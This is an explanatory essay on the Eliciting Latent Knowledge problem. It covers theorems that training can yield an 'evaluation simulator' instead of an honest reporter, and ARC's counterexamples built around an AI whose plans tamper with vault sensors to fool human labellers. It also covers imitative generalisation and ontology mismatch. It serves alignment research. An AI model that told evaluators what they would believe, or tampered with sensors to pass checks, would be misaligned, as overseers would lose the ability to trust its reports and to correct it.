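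Theorem 4.1 shows that if an agent's observations settle the value of *Y* and the agent is capable enough, its best guess is always correct, so its honest answers are the same as the truthful ones. The proof relies on Richens and Everitt's earlier theorem that if an agent's regret stays below δ under any change to certain parts of its environment, the probabilities in its model are within some multiple *c*δ of the true ones. When the observations settle *Y*, the true model gives the correct value a probability of 1, so the agent's model gives it at least 1 − *c*δ. If that is above one half, the correct value is the most probable one in the agent's model and therefore its best guess.

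For such agents, rewarding true answers also rewards honest ones, which is the argument for training on reliable labels. The theorem holds for almost all environments in which the agent makes one decision that affects only its score. This condition fits a reporter answering questions about recorded clips, but it fits less well once people act on the answers.

### The lemma and the two impossibility theorems

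In this framework, a training strategy consists of an objective, a way of collecting data, and an algorithm that turns an initial agent into a trained one. The objective can depend only on variables that the developers observe. The training distributions are versions of the environment with some probabilities changed, for instance one with more code by beginners. An agent is "robustly capable" on these distributions if its policy is optimal in every one.

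Lemma 1 concerns two objectives, *U* and *Ũ*. They are ambiguous if they have the same optimal policies throughout the training distributions. They diverge substantially if, on some other distribution, every policy optimal for *Ũ* scores far below the best possible on *U*. Suppose the developers train on *U* with a strategy that may output any robustly capable agent. If some *Ũ* is ambiguous with *U* and diverges substantially from it, the strategy may output an agent that pursues *Ũ* in new situations.

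To prove this, Friedl and colleagues take an agent that is optimal for *Ũ* in every distribution. During training, anything optimal for *Ũ* is also optimal for *U*, so this agent is robustly capable on *U* and the strategy may output it. In the distribution where the objectives diverge, the agent performs very well on *Ũ* and badly on *U*, which is how they define goal misgeneralisation.

According to Theorem 5.1, every robustly capable agent is dishonest if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes. The agent is then an evaluation simulator, which answers with the evaluator's best guess. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent observes in some training distribution, the best guess at the evaluator's verdict differs from the best guess at the truth.

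Suppose the engineer always overlooks a certain rounding error that the agent can detect. When the agent sees code with this error, it recognizes that the code is probably wrong but predicts that the engineer will call it "correct". The agent is scored on matching the engineer's verdict, so a capable agent gives the optimal answer, "correct". For the same reason, the direct translator has a higher loss than the human simulator when labels contain predictable errors.

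The proof fixes the agent's answers only in the training distributions, which is less than the phrase "evaluation simulator" might suggest. An agent that was honest about everything except the rounding mistake would satisfy the theorem, and it could still report other subtle flaws after deployment. The step from capability to an accurate model also relies on Richens and Everitt's result, which requires low regret under a wide range of changes to the environment, so good performance on a narrow training set would not be enough.

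Theorem 5.2 assumes that the evaluator is right in every training distribution but makes mistakes in at least one distribution outside them. If the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, it may output an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

The proof defines two objectives and applies Lemma 1:

- *U* = 1 if the answer is the most probable true value of *Y*, and 0 otherwise
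- *Ũ* = 1 if *D* = *E*, and 0 otherwise

In training, the evaluator's verdict is always the true value, so the same policies are optimal for both objectives, which makes the objectives ambiguous. Outside training, the verdict is wrong on at least one question. On that question, the true answer scores 1 on *U* and 0 on *Ũ*, while the evaluator's answer scores 0 on *U* and 1 on *Ũ*. The evaluation simulator is the agent that is optimal for *Ũ* everywhere, and by Lemma 1 the strategy may output it.

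In the code example, both agents mark a program with an obvious bug as incorrect. If the engineer can't find a program's flaw, the honest agent still marks it as incorrect, but the evaluation simulator marks it as correct. One such disagreement doesn't make the objectives diverge substantially, because the definition requires a large gap in the average score. The argument holds if the new distribution contains many such programs, as it would if someone were writing them to fool the engineer.

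### How much of the conclusion the indifference assumption contains

Theorem 5.2 follows almost directly from its premise that training may output any robustly capable agent. The theorem shows that the evaluation simulator is such an agent whenever the evaluator is perfect in training and fallible elsewhere, so training may output the simulator. This generalizes ARC's tie, since it holds for any evaluator, human or automatic, and does not require the agent to be a predictor with a reporter attached.

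The preprint's abstract makes a broader claim than the theorem supports. It rules out any training strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour and is certain to produce an honest agent, without mentioning indifference. If a training method reliably produced a translator rather than a simulator whenever both fitted the data, it would not be indifferent, so the theorem would not apply to it, even if its feedback depended only on behaviour. The preprint's conclusion includes the indifference condition and matches the proof.

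Much then depends on what "indifferent" means. Under the formal definition in the appendix, a strategy is indifferent between two agents if its algorithm may output either one from any starting point, "for all the developers know". This could mean that the algorithm itself must treat the two agents alike, or that the developers can't tell which of them it will produce.

### Whether gradient descent is indifferent

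If indifference is a property of the algorithm, ordinary gradient descent is not indifferent between the two reporters. If it starts at a direct translator that fits every label exactly, the gradient is zero and it stays there. It isn't neutral from other starting points either, as a made-up reporter with two weights shows.

Let *t* be +1 if the predictor's state represents the diamond as on the pedestal and −1 if it doesn't. Let *h* be +1 if a person would believe the diamond is there and −1 if they wouldn't. The reporter outputs *w₁t* + *w₂h*, and a positive output means "yes". In training, *t*, *h* and the label are always equal, so the squared loss is (*w₁* + *w₂* − 1)². The weights (1, 0) give the direct translator and (0, 1) the human simulator. Both have zero loss, as does every other pair of weights that adds up to 1.

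From (0, 0), gradient descent raises both weights equally and ends at (0.5, 0.5). Changing the starting weights, or doubling the size of the signal that carries *h*, leads to a different result:

| Starting weights | Signal for *h* | Final weights | Output under undetectable tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | *h* | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 (undecided) |
| (0.3, 0) | *h* | (0.65, 0.35) | −0.3 ("no") |
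| (0, 0) | 2*h* | (0.2, 0.4) | +0.6 ("yes") |

All three reporters have zero loss, and adding any number of training scenes would not change the final weights. In each row, gradient descent reliably arrives at one reporter, but the labels don't determine which one.

The result (0.5, 0.5) follows from a general theorem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that when a linear least-squares problem has many exact solutions, gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) starting from the origin converges to the one with the smallest Euclidean norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared weights. The squared weights of (0.5, 0.5) sum to 0.5, while those of the translator and the simulator each sum to 1.

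Researchers know much less about realistic networks. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) fully describes the solution that gradient descent selects for models with one or two neurons of a common type, on high-dimensional data that meet certain conditions. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) covers another simplified type of network, in which the selected solution depends on the starting weights, the step size and the entire path of the weights during training. Results like these are not enough to predict which reporter a large network will learn.

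Training can also keep changing the weights after the loss reaches zero. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) analyses stochastic gradient descent (SGD) in a network whose zero-loss solutions form a continuous surface. If every step adds fresh random noise to the labels, the noise repeatedly pushes the weights off the surface and the gradient pulls them back. Over many steps, the weights slowly drift along the surface towards flatter solutions, where small changes to the weights raise the loss less. The drift takes on the order of 1/η² steps for a step size of η, or about a million steps if η is 0.001. Without this noise, the gradient for every example is zero once the fit is exact, so the weights stay where they are.

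None of these results gives a reason to expect the honest reporter. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that many explanations of deep learning's success rely on a bias in training toward "simple" solutions, such as those with a small norm. No theorem connects that sort of simplicity in a single model to good performance on new data, and there is even less reason to assume a connection when the new data come from a different distribution. Knowing that gradient descent favours some solutions over others does not settle which reporter it favours.

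If indifference is about what the developers know, it describes their present situation well, because they can't rule out that training will produce the simulator. Theorem 5.2 then means that perfect labels won't let them determine whether it will. This result is useful, but it could stop applying if someone learned more about training, even if the training itself stayed the same.

### "May", and feedback on behaviour alone

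Neither the tie nor Theorem 5.2 establishes how likely training is to produce the simulator. The theorem would apply equally if one random start in a million led to the simulator or if all but one did. The possibility of failure is enough for ARC's worst-case standard, but a developer deciding whether to rely on a particular reporter would want to know how likely that failure is.

The restriction to behaviour also applies to cleverer ways of rewarding answers, including mechanisms economists have designed to give people a reason to reveal what they know. In a Vickrey auction, for instance, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so bidders do best to offer what the object is worth to them. Friedl and colleagues explain why such mechanisms don't make training favour the honest agent. An auction gives an incentive to someone whose goals are already fixed, and the auctioneer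 has to hand over the object. Training has to shape the agent's goals so that it answers honestly later, when no reward depends on the answer. Rules that score forecasts don't solve the problem either, because they need the true outcome as an input.

The restriction also covers proposals that vary the quality of the feedback. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes training a language model under oversight of varying quality, conditioning its answers on that quality, and then eliciting answers fit for an "ideal" evaluator in deployment. This might work if models extrapolate in the intended way. But the feedback still concerns only what the model does, and no ideal evaluator took part in training, so a model could fit all the feedback and still simulate a fallible evaluator.

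The theorem does not cover interpretability methods, which analyse a network's internal workings. The direct translator and the human simulator compute their answers differently even where the answers agree, so Friedl and colleagues suggest using these methods as a source of feedback. Developers who rely on answers alone need correctly labelled training scenes in which the two reporters disagree.

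## Why harder cases and better-informed labellers do not separate the two

To get a correctly labelled scene on which the two reporters disagree, the trainers need footage that fools anyone watching it and another way to find out what happened. ARC considered installing more sensors, having the person who did the tampering write the label, and using AI to help labellers understand more. Each method produces labels that the human simulator described so far gets wrong, but a reporter that simulates a better-informed human can fit them as well as the translator does.

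### More cameras and sensors

Suppose the owner adds a second camera, a microphone and a seismograph. One of them might detect a theft that the first camera misses. Christiano and colleagues do not want to depend on this, because sophisticated plans might defeat the new sensors too and the owner would have to keep adding more. Sending someone to look has the same problems, because a human visitor is one more sensor. In the worst case, the system incapacitates the visitor and writes the visitor's report itself.

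Extra sensors might still improve the training labels. Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers showing labellers, before they answer, readings from a second set of sensors that the predictor never has to forecast. A simulator that works only from the original footage and the actions will then get some labels wrong, because it lacks information that the labellers have.

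The simulator that survives estimates the missing readings. If *ê* is its estimate of what the extra sensors recorded, then in the earlier notation:

- new simulator: answer = read( infer( *v₁*, *a*, *v₂*, *ê* ) )

Simulating a labeller who sees data from extra sensors need not take much more computation than simulating the original labeller. The predictor's state may already contain signs of where the sensors are, or the AI may have learned where the trainers usually put them. The AI can work out what a particular microphone would have recorded, and include that in what it imagines the labeller seeing, without being certain that the microphone exists. A reporter that does this fails when a plan tampers with the extra sensors too.

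Another proposal is to install different sensors at random in each training episode and train a model to predict a sensor's reading from its description. The trainers could then ask the model to predict the readings of many sensors that nobody installed. But every description in training belonged to a real sensor. If the model can tell that a described sensor doesn't exist, it might treat the description as a sign that something odd has happened to the data, and its prediction could be useless. Even a sensible prediction might not help, because a system that finds and tampers with every sensor would have tampered with the imaginary one too if it had been installed, so the model would correctly predict a false reading.

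The owner could also investigate afterwards, for example by asking a second AI for an experiment that would reveal any tampering. But an experiment can itself tamper with the vault and produce alarming results where nothing was wrong before. One remedy would be to treat the vault as suspicious only if a short sequence of actions leads to an alarming result, assuming that exposing old tampering takes fewer steps than creating new tampering. In ARC's counterexample, tampering that took 10*N* + 100 steps takes *N* steps to expose. Tampering that took 200 steps would then take only 10 to expose, but tampering that took 2,100 steps would take 200. Since someone could produce an alarming result in an untouched vault in little more than 100 steps, the vault with 2,100 steps of tampering would look safer than the untouched one.

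People might still recognise undetectable tampering from the actions if it closely resembles detectable tampering, perhaps because the two start with the same steps. ARC's counterexample is an AI whose first action is to install a device that will cut power to its motors if it departs from its next 50,000 planned actions. Changing action 34,279 to make the tampering visible would set off the device and prevent the tampering. In a more realistic version, small early changes have unpredictable effects later, so any plan for visible tampering has to differ from the undetectable plan from the start.

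Some of these counterexamples require a more capable AI than others. A model that predicts video seems well able to estimate a microphone's reading, but defeating every possible experiment might take something like ARC's army of tiny machines that replace the objects in the room with working imitations. ARC claims only that these failures are possible, and accepts that the hopes behind the proposals may hold in practice.

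### An operator who labels the tampering

Christiano and colleagues suggest letting a trusted person operate the vault by hand and try to fool other people who are watching. The operator then labels the clip, and doesn't need to detect the trick because they planned it. A person can only operate the vault in fairly simple ways, but the labels will be correct in some cases where an observer would have been wrong.

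Suppose the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could find by looking. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around number 9. An observer studies the footage and the list of actions and considers numbers 12, 90 and 17. None of those three is related to the actions, so the observer concludes that the camera is working. The observer could have understood vulnerability 9 but didn't think of it.

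A reporter that simulates this observer also answers that the diamond is safe, but the operator labelled it gone. The clip therefore favours the translator by as much as a predictable error favoured the simulator in the earlier illustration. About 218 such clips would outweigh a built-in preference of 1,000 nats for the observer's simulator.

The translator will still get a label wrong when an operator's trick also fools the predictor. ARC accepts the resulting penalty because the translator at least avoids mistakes caused by failing to consider the right vulnerability.

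However, the operator's advantage over the observer is limited. Both have the same concepts, and the observer could follow the plan if the operator explained it. A reporter could therefore simulate a more thorough observer. This reporter checks all hundred vulnerabilities, finds that the actions exploit number 9, and answers that the diamond is gone. In terms of Bayes nets, it keeps the human net but does better inference in it than any real person would.

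Perfect inference would take far too much computation. If an operator encrypts a message, for instance, an equally clever observer might need an impossibly long time to recover it. But the simulator only needs to do the best inference it can, and ARC argues that this is enough to match the translator in training:

- If the predictor works out that the operator exploited vulnerability 9, a simulator with enough computation can find the same vulnerability among the hundred. Both reporters answer correctly.
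- If the predictor does not notice the trick, the translator has nothing to report. Both reporters answer incorrectly.

The label does not favour the translator in either case. The first case depends on the simulator having enough computation to find, using human concepts, what the predictor found in its own way. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge important subtleties here. If searching through human explanations takes much more computation than translating the predictor's conclusion, a limit on computation might separate the two reporters, though the labels alone would not.

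The translator and the thorough simulator give different answers when the strong planner finds an attack that isn't among the hundred. In ARC's example, the attack exploits a fact about transistors that no person knows, using an innocent-looking pattern of operations to corrupt the camera's memory. The translator reports the tampering because the predictor has inferred it. The thorough simulator checks every vulnerability that people could think of, rules them all out, and answers that the diamond is safe.

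No human operator could have designed the attack in this plan, so a reporter trained on operators' labels need not treat the plan as deliberate and infer the operator's aim from it. An operator who carried it out would have hit on it by accident and would be as surprised by the theft as anyone. A reporter that predicts the operator's answer could therefore still answer that the diamond is safe. ARC admits that such an accident is so improbable that some other explanation is likelier, but it thinks a model could generalise in this way because its training never included anything so improbable. A reporter that did look for a likelier explanation might settle on one that is no better, such as that someone had killed the operator and a more intelligent AI was now making the decisions.

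### AI assistants that extend human understanding

If people lack the concept that would expose an attack, they could try to learn it. Individuals do this by reading, studying and considering arguments, and humanity as a whole does it by running experiments and proposing new hypotheses. Christiano and colleagues call all of this "doing science" and model it as adding nodes to the human Bayes net and changing existing ones. A predictor may learn too quickly for ordinary science to keep up, so they consider using AI assistants to speed science up.

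The assistants might mislead people. Debate and iterated amplification, the two techniques ARC suggested for keeping an AI critic honest, aim to prevent this. Recursive reward modelling has the same aim. Assistants that can already handle easier tasks help people evaluate an AI's work on a harder one, and the AI is then rewarded based on those evaluations.

All three work roughly by breaking a task into smaller and smaller tasks until a person can check the smallest directly. None is fully worked out, and ARC thinks there may be no safe way to train such assistants. For the sake of argument, it assumes that they work, and that the assistants do science and report the results honestly, as far as their abilities, time and resources allow. Christiano had already spent some time on the problems with debate and amplification, and he thought the worst difficulties were those that remain under this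 assumption.

With this help, the operator learns new physics, uses it to plan attacks that no unassisted person could devise, and labels the results. If the assistants discover and explain the fact about transistors, the operator can corrupt the camera's memory on purpose and label the diamond as gone. The simulator that checks only the original hundred vulnerabilities gets this wrong, however carefully it checks them.

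The remaining simulator makes the best inferences it can with the extended set of concepts. It can use whatever an assisted labeller could have learned, so it detects the memory attack. ARC says it would answer every training question correctly, as far as the labellers and their assistants could tell. It fails on attacks that depend on something the predictor has learned but the assistants haven't managed to explain.

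The counterexample requires that such knowledge exists. ARC argues for this by comparing how much computation gradient descent and science need to produce knowledge. Gradient descent changes a predictor's weights in whatever way improves its predictions, and nobody has to understand the change. Science, even when AI speeds it up, extends people's picture of the world through steps they can follow. No known correspondence links the two kinds of step, so there is no particular reason to expect them to produce the same knowledge for the same amount of computation. Either might need less for a given subject. If gradient descent needs much less for some of what the predictor knows, then assistants good enough to teach people all of it would take much more computation to train than the predictor.

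ARC illustrates this with AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein. ARC finds it very plausible that a more powerful successor would take significantly more resources to train if it also had to break down and explain why a particular protein folds as it does. Biology could then reach a point where the best way to make predictions is to train large networks about which people know little except that they predict well.

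AlphaFold already fits part of this description. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* calls its accuracy extraordinary but says it provides no explanatory model that a person could internalise. The essay compares this with the epicycles astronomers used for a thousand years to predict the planets' motions without understanding them. Both examples show that accurate predictions can come without an explanation, but not how much more work an explanation would have taken. In contrast, the essay describes Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's equations for the nerve impulse, which have only four variables, yet predicted the impulse's shape and explained how sodium and potassium produce it. The essay says that prediction and understanding came together in this way for most of the history of science.

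*Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives a more abstract comparison, in which people use AI to find a large prime number with some additional property. The search checks each candidate *n* with the Fermat test, which asks whether *a*ⁿ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *n*. Primes pass for every *a* that is not a multiple of *n*, and most other numbers fail. But a few composite numbers, the Carmichael numbers, pass for every *a* with which they share no factor. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. If the additional property is rare among primes and common among composites, the search may well return a Carmichael number. In ARC's analogy, passing the test corresponds to sensors showing what people hope to see.

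Mathematicians have stronger tests that Carmichael numbers don't pass, but ARC asks the reader to imagine a world in which gradient descent can find the Fermat test and people have no algorithm that can learn a stronger one. The example illustrates a gap between useful knowledge and the ability to check it. It is not evidence that the gap exists, since both kinds of primality test take little compute.

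### Why ARC limits the extra computation

The third counterexample depends on a limit on computation. ARC compares any solution with an "unaligned benchmark", the system that developers would train if they ignored whether it answered honestly. A solution may use only slightly more computation to train than the benchmark. The resulting model must also run about as fast as the benchmark and do the original task about as well.

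Ideally, the extra computation would grow more slowly than the benchmark's, so it would add a smaller percentage as models grew. For example, if it grew with the square root, a benchmark that took 10,000 units of computation would need 100 extra units, or 1%, and one that took a million would need 1,000, or 0.1%.

The limit exists because of competition. Christiano and colleagues agree that people could avoid the problem by not building systems that choose incomprehensible plans. But they worry that such systems might be very effective, which would give someone a strong incentive to build them despite the risks. A safe alternative that costs ten times as much would leave most of that incentive in place.

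The counterexample depends on the budget being limited. The Alignment Research Center expects that people could eventually understand the facts in question, given enough time or enough help from AI, but not within the available budget. If the budget were unlimited and the assistants taught labellers everything the predictor knew, a simulator of those labellers might still fit the training data as well as the direct translator, so the labels still wouldn't separate the two. But if the simulator could also do the necessary inference, it would report the memory attack and every other attack the predictor had noticed, so it wouldn't matter which reporter training produced.

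So this counterexample should be less convincing to someone who doubts that honest AI has to be almost as cheap as the alternative. If the law kept unaligned systems off the market, for instance, developers might be able to spend several times the benchmark's cost on assistants. Whether that would be enough depends on the size of the gap, which ARC doesn't estimate.

The gap could also turn out to be small. ARC says a builder could defeat the counterexample by showing that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can, using similar resources. ARC doesn't see how to show this, because the breaker can reply that any experiment the builder suggests would not have revealed the fact in question. Under ARC's worst-case rules, the breaker wins if there is even one kind of knowledge that people lack the resources to learn.

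Outside the game, the question is empirical, and the answer may differ by subject. ARC itself suggests that science might do better than gradient descent if an AI came to understand the world in terms of a deeper physical theory. People might find it unusually efficient to work out that theory and how its parts make up familiar objects. A direct test for any subject would compare the computation needed to train an accurate predictor with the computation needed to train assistants that can bring people to the same accuracy. ARC reports no such comparison, so its claim about the computation required remains a plausible conjecture.

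### A better-informed simulator each time

The operator and the assistants both provide correct training labels for attacks that would previously have gone unnoticed. The table shows which attacks each reporter would catch, assuming the predictor has inferred what happened in every case.

| How the plan defeats the camera | Simulator of the observer | Best inference in human concepts | Best inference in AI-extended concepts | Direct translator |
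|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability 12, which the observer checks | catches | catches | catches | catches |
| Vulnerability 9, which the observer doesn't think of | misses | catches | catches | catches |
| A physical effect that assistants can explain within the budget | misses | misses | catches | catches |
| A physical effect that only the predictor has learned | misses | misses | misses | catches |

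The operator can add the second row to the training set, and the assistants can add the third. Only the fourth row would separate the direct translator from the last simulator, and nobody within the budget can label it correctly. Recruiting more experts would not solve this. ARC already assumes that labellers pool their knowledge, with each person labelling the cases they understand, so a new expert only moves some attacks out of the fourth row. A reporter could learn to simulate whatever reasoning the labellers can do together.

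The Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes the breaker's general tactic as looking for cases where "you get what you train for". If a method rewards agreement with certain labels, the breaker considers a model that does whatever produces that agreement. ARC therefore suspects that better data alone cannot solve the problem and that the loss must also depend on the model's internal structure. It allows for a possible exception, in which the AI helps compute the loss, perhaps by assisting the labellers, in a way that makes the loss too hard for a bad reporter to game.

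The table also shows progress, since each improvement in the labels rules out a reporter that would have missed more attacks. How much this helps depends on how many plans the planner considers. Suppose only one plan in a million now fools the reporter. A planner that considers a thousand plans will probably find none of these. A planner that considers a billion will find about a thousand, and it may choose one if the footage looks better than anything an honest plan could produce. Better labels could therefore make a weaker system safe enough to use while leaving a stronger one dangerous.

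### What ARC would do with the data

ARC rejects these measures as a complete solution but would still use them. Christiano and colleagues describe what they would do if someone handed them a powerful AI with unrealistically little time to prepare. They would collect labels from different people and have a small number of examples labelled with extreme care. They would also use debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling as far as possible to improve the labellers' understanding, and apply these methods to deliberately tricky scenes. They think this may have a good chance of catching many bad reporters.

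They would also train several reporters on different data, some on cautious labels with as few errors as possible and others on scenes chosen to be as hard as possible for a simulator. These aims conflict because people are more likely to mislabel hard scenes. Where possible, they would train some reporters on data the predictor had never seen, so that the predictor couldn't reliably predict what the labellers could detect.

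ARC would then reject a plan if any reporter reported tampering. If nine reporters answer that the diamond is safe and one answers that it's gone, the owner should reject the plan. ARC reasons that a reporter that did well in training but fails on new cases has most likely learned something like simulating a person. Such a reporter gives the answer a person would give, so an alarming answer that no person would have given probably doesn't come from simulating one. This reasoning fails if training rewards the reporters for alarming answers or for disagreeing with one another. The rule will also reject some good plans, because one mistaken alarm is enough to reject a plan.

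With this arrangement, only one reporter has to detect any given problem, so the trainers can try many kinds of data without worrying that one bad choice will ruin the result. ARC finds it plausible that these methods, together with penalties on how the reporters compute their answers, would work in practice in straightforward cases, but thinks they would almost certainly fail for models large enough to have learned to carry out searches of their own.

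Some people ARC has spoken to see this as a reason to rely on weaker systems. They hope to use methods like debate to train AI whose work people can still check piece by piece, then have it help find a more lasting solution. This would avoid the third counterexample as long as the AI assistants kept up with the systems they were helping people check. ARC worries that competitors might not wait.

To deal with the worst case, ARC tried to remove the gap in efficiency between gradient descent and science. If gradient descent learns some things more efficiently, people could use it to improve their own picture of the world. This is the idea behind a proposal called imitative generalisation, but the improved picture might no longer contain anything that people would recognise as a diamond.

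## Why the failure was recast as a mismatch of ontologies

Imitative generalisation, the last of ARC's strategies for collecting better labels, uses gradient descent to find a better picture of the world for people to adopt. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, an introduction to the idea, describes the aim as letting a model's overseers learn or access everything the model knows.

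### Letting people adopt the best model

Christiano and colleagues describe three steps. The trainers first define a space of possible changes to the human Bayes net, such as new nodes for the behaviour of transistors. They then train a model to forecast what a person, helped by AI assistants, would predict after adopting any given change. Finally, they search for the change that leads to the best predictions, with a penalty for changes that people find improbable. For a proposed change *z*, the search maximises something like:

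score( *z* ) = ln P( *z* ) + Σ ln p( *v₂* | *v₁*, *a*, *z* )

Here P(*z*) is how probable people consider the change before seeing the data. The sum measures how well a person who had adopted the change would predict the second part of each clip. If people think one change is a million times less probable than another, its predictions must score about 13.8 nats better to make up the difference. ARC wants to combine the efficiency of gradient descent with something closer to people's own sense of what is plausible.

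A human operator then adopts the winning change, uses it to plan attacks on the vault, and labels the results. If the change includes the fact about transistors, the operator can correctly label the attack on the camera's memory. A simulator limited to what assisted science can explain gets that attack wrong. ARC considers imitative generalisation even more speculative than debate or iterated amplification, but assumes for the sake of argument that it works.

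The operator still has to be able to say where the diamond is. ARC hopes the new net would add transistors and leave "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. But the search rewards accurate predictions of footage and does nothing to protect particular nodes. Suppose one change keeps all the familiar nodes, while another replaces them with unfamiliar ones and predicts each clip better by 0.01 nats. After 10,000 clips, the second is ahead by 100 nats, enough to outweigh a prior judgement of about 10⁴³ to 1 against it. People's sense of what is plausible acts as a fixed preference here, so enough data will overcome it, just as enough labelling errors overcame a fixed preference for the direct translator.

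In ARC's worst case, the best net drops every familiar node. The operator can then predict the footage extremely well but can't say whether there is a diamond in the room. The net might instead keep a node called "diamond" but change its meaning. Christiano and colleagues think this would be just as bad, or worse if nobody noticed, since the operator would keep labeling confidently.

People might avoid this by using gradient descent only for self-contained subjects like transistors and leaving their understanding of everyday objects alone. ARC mentions this hope but sets it aside, in keeping with its focus on the worst case.

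### From better labels to the right correspondence

People may be able to understand a model they could never have discovered. ARC imagines aliens who simulate our universe and give us the code, enough computing power to run it, and a renderer that turns the simulation into a video of us walking around and talking. Working out the rules from scratch might have taken us tens of thousands of years. With the code, we could watch the computation step by step and compare it with the video. We might need only a few years to find which parts of the simulation correspond to which everyday objects, and the answer might seem obviously right once we found it.

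The trainers already have a model that represents the vault well enough to predict the footage, but they lack a correspondence between the model's variables and their own. An ontology here is the set of variables and concepts a person or model uses to represent the world. ARC calls the search for the correct correspondence ontology identification. If people could recognise that correspondence, they might be able to define a loss that trains a reporter to use it.

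ARC wants to describe how people would recognise the right correspondence for any net they might receive, rather than just hope they would know it when they saw it. ARC would accept a procedure that takes too long to run in practice if there were good reasons to believe that a team with enough time would succeed.

A naive search can return the human simulator again. Christiano's 2021 post on mismatched models of the world shows why, by writing both reporters as correspondences. If *s′* is a state in the machine's model, the corresponding state *s* in the human model is:

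- direct translator: *s* = *c*( *s′* )
- human simulator: *s* = infer( render( *s′* ) )

Here *render* produces the footage for *s′*. In the aliens' universe, the simulator's version would mean ignoring the code and watching the video. This version still assigns a human state to every machine state, so a search for any correspondence that fits the easy cases could return it.

Suppose the machine's model has a state REAL′, in which the diamond is on the pedestal, and a state FAKE′, in which the diamond is gone but the camera shows a perfect fake image of it. The human model has corresponding states REAL and FAKE. The correct correspondence sends REAL′ to REAL and FAKE′ to FAKE, but the simulator's correspondence sends both to REAL.

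Christiano considered whether a preference for smooth correspondences might select the correct one over the simulator's. In some states close to FAKE′, the false picture has a visible flaw, and both correspondences map those states to something like FAKE. A slight change in the machine's state can therefore make the simulator's correspondence jump from REAL to FAKE, while the correct one hardly changes. But applying this preference requires knowing which of the machine's states are close together. People know what counts as a small change in their own model, and they need a correspondence to apply that knowledge to the machine's. The simulator's correspondence would do this too, and would introduce its own errors.

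ARC also has no definition of the correct correspondence. Informally, it thinks both nets predict well because their nodes correspond to real things, so a translation should go from the machine's nodes to those things and then to the human nodes. Christiano and colleagues admit that they can't say precisely why anyone should expect such translations to exist.

### Three kinds of mismatch

The standard example is a difference in physics. People might describe the world in terms of solid objects and fluids while the machine models it as atoms, or people might use today's particle physics while the machine uses vibrating strings. ARC finds such examples useful but doesn't think this kind of mismatch is very likely. It might also be among the easier kinds to deal with, since human science may keep up with the machine's physics, and the right training penalty might select the translation fairly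 easily.

A machine could also use higher-level concepts that people lack. ARC imagines one that makes long-term predictions from strange principles about how ideas spread through society, without variables for what individuals believe or want. Those principles would still have implications for individuals, and the machine should be good at predicting what people will say. A reporter asked what someone wants could predict what that person would say, which may be easier than working out the answer from the machine's principles.

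ARC worries most about "messy" mismatches, in which the machine's concepts are neither higher-level nor lower-level than ours and may not be anything a person would call a concept. Rules about how to think might be mixed with beliefs about particular things, or the machine might reason from many correlations that capture real regularities but aren't organised into levels. ARC's evidence comes from the language models of 2021, whose internal computations included some recognisable structures and much that nobody could interpret. This is weak evidence for alien concepts, because people may have lacked the tools to find familiar ones. ARC thought it possible that the models used mostly human concepts, but also that they might become harder to understand as they approached and passed human ability.

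The AI may also have concepts for things people don't know about. Someone who has never heard of bacteria can understand that Alice is ill, but a translation into their terms leaves out the cause, so the course of her illness looks like chance. Christiano first expected this to be a severe problem. He later tentatively concluded that it was probably manageable, because events people can't understand matter only if they have consequences people can understand. Suppose tiny machines slightly biased people's brains towards choosing to make more paperclips. Each event in the brain would look random, but an AI that knew about the bias could report that the events favoured paperclips, and people could understand this without understanding the machines.

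### Earlier versions of the problem

Ten years before ARC's report, de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, described what happens when an agent replaces its model of the world. Suppose programmers give an agent the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, and define that goal by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, where atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined, it no longer has an obvious way to tell which states meet the goal. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. Programmers could avoid it by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this solution because people care about the world outside the agent, and the agent might manipulate the readings, which only stand in for that world.

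He proposes translating each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one, and then applying the old goal. To find this translation, φ, he also looks for a reverse translation, so that each model can be used to approximate the other's predictions. Translating a state of the new model into the old one, predicting the effect of an action there, and translating the result back should give nearly the same answer as predicting directly in the new model. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models' predictions of sensor readings should match. The method adds up the KL divergences between these predictions and searches for the pair of translations with the smallest total.

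De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best of ten searches matched the corridors' left ends and right ends, and split the new middle square about equally between the old corridor's two inner squares. The agent therefore still wanted to stand at the right end.

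This result is sensible, but the right-hand end has its own sensor reading, so a translation based only on readings would have found it too. Christiano and colleagues consider a case where the readings are misleading. If tampering makes state X look to people exactly like a harmless state Y, de Blanc's criterion favours translating X as Y, because this reproduces the behaviour people expect from Y. The criterion penalises a translation that merges two states of the new model, since translating back can't separate them. But some merging is unavoidable if the machine's model has far more states than the human one. De Blanc described the method as ad hoc, limited to one class of models and too slow for large ones.

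*The Pointers Problem*, a 2020 essay by John Wentworth, describes a related difficulty that can arise without an agent changing its model. People value things, such as trees and the happiness of strangers, that they infer from what they see and hear. Wentworth asks what, if anything, these variables in a person's model correspond to in the world or in another agent's model. An AI that uses the person's model may predict badly, but if it uses a different one, the things the person values may not be defined in it.

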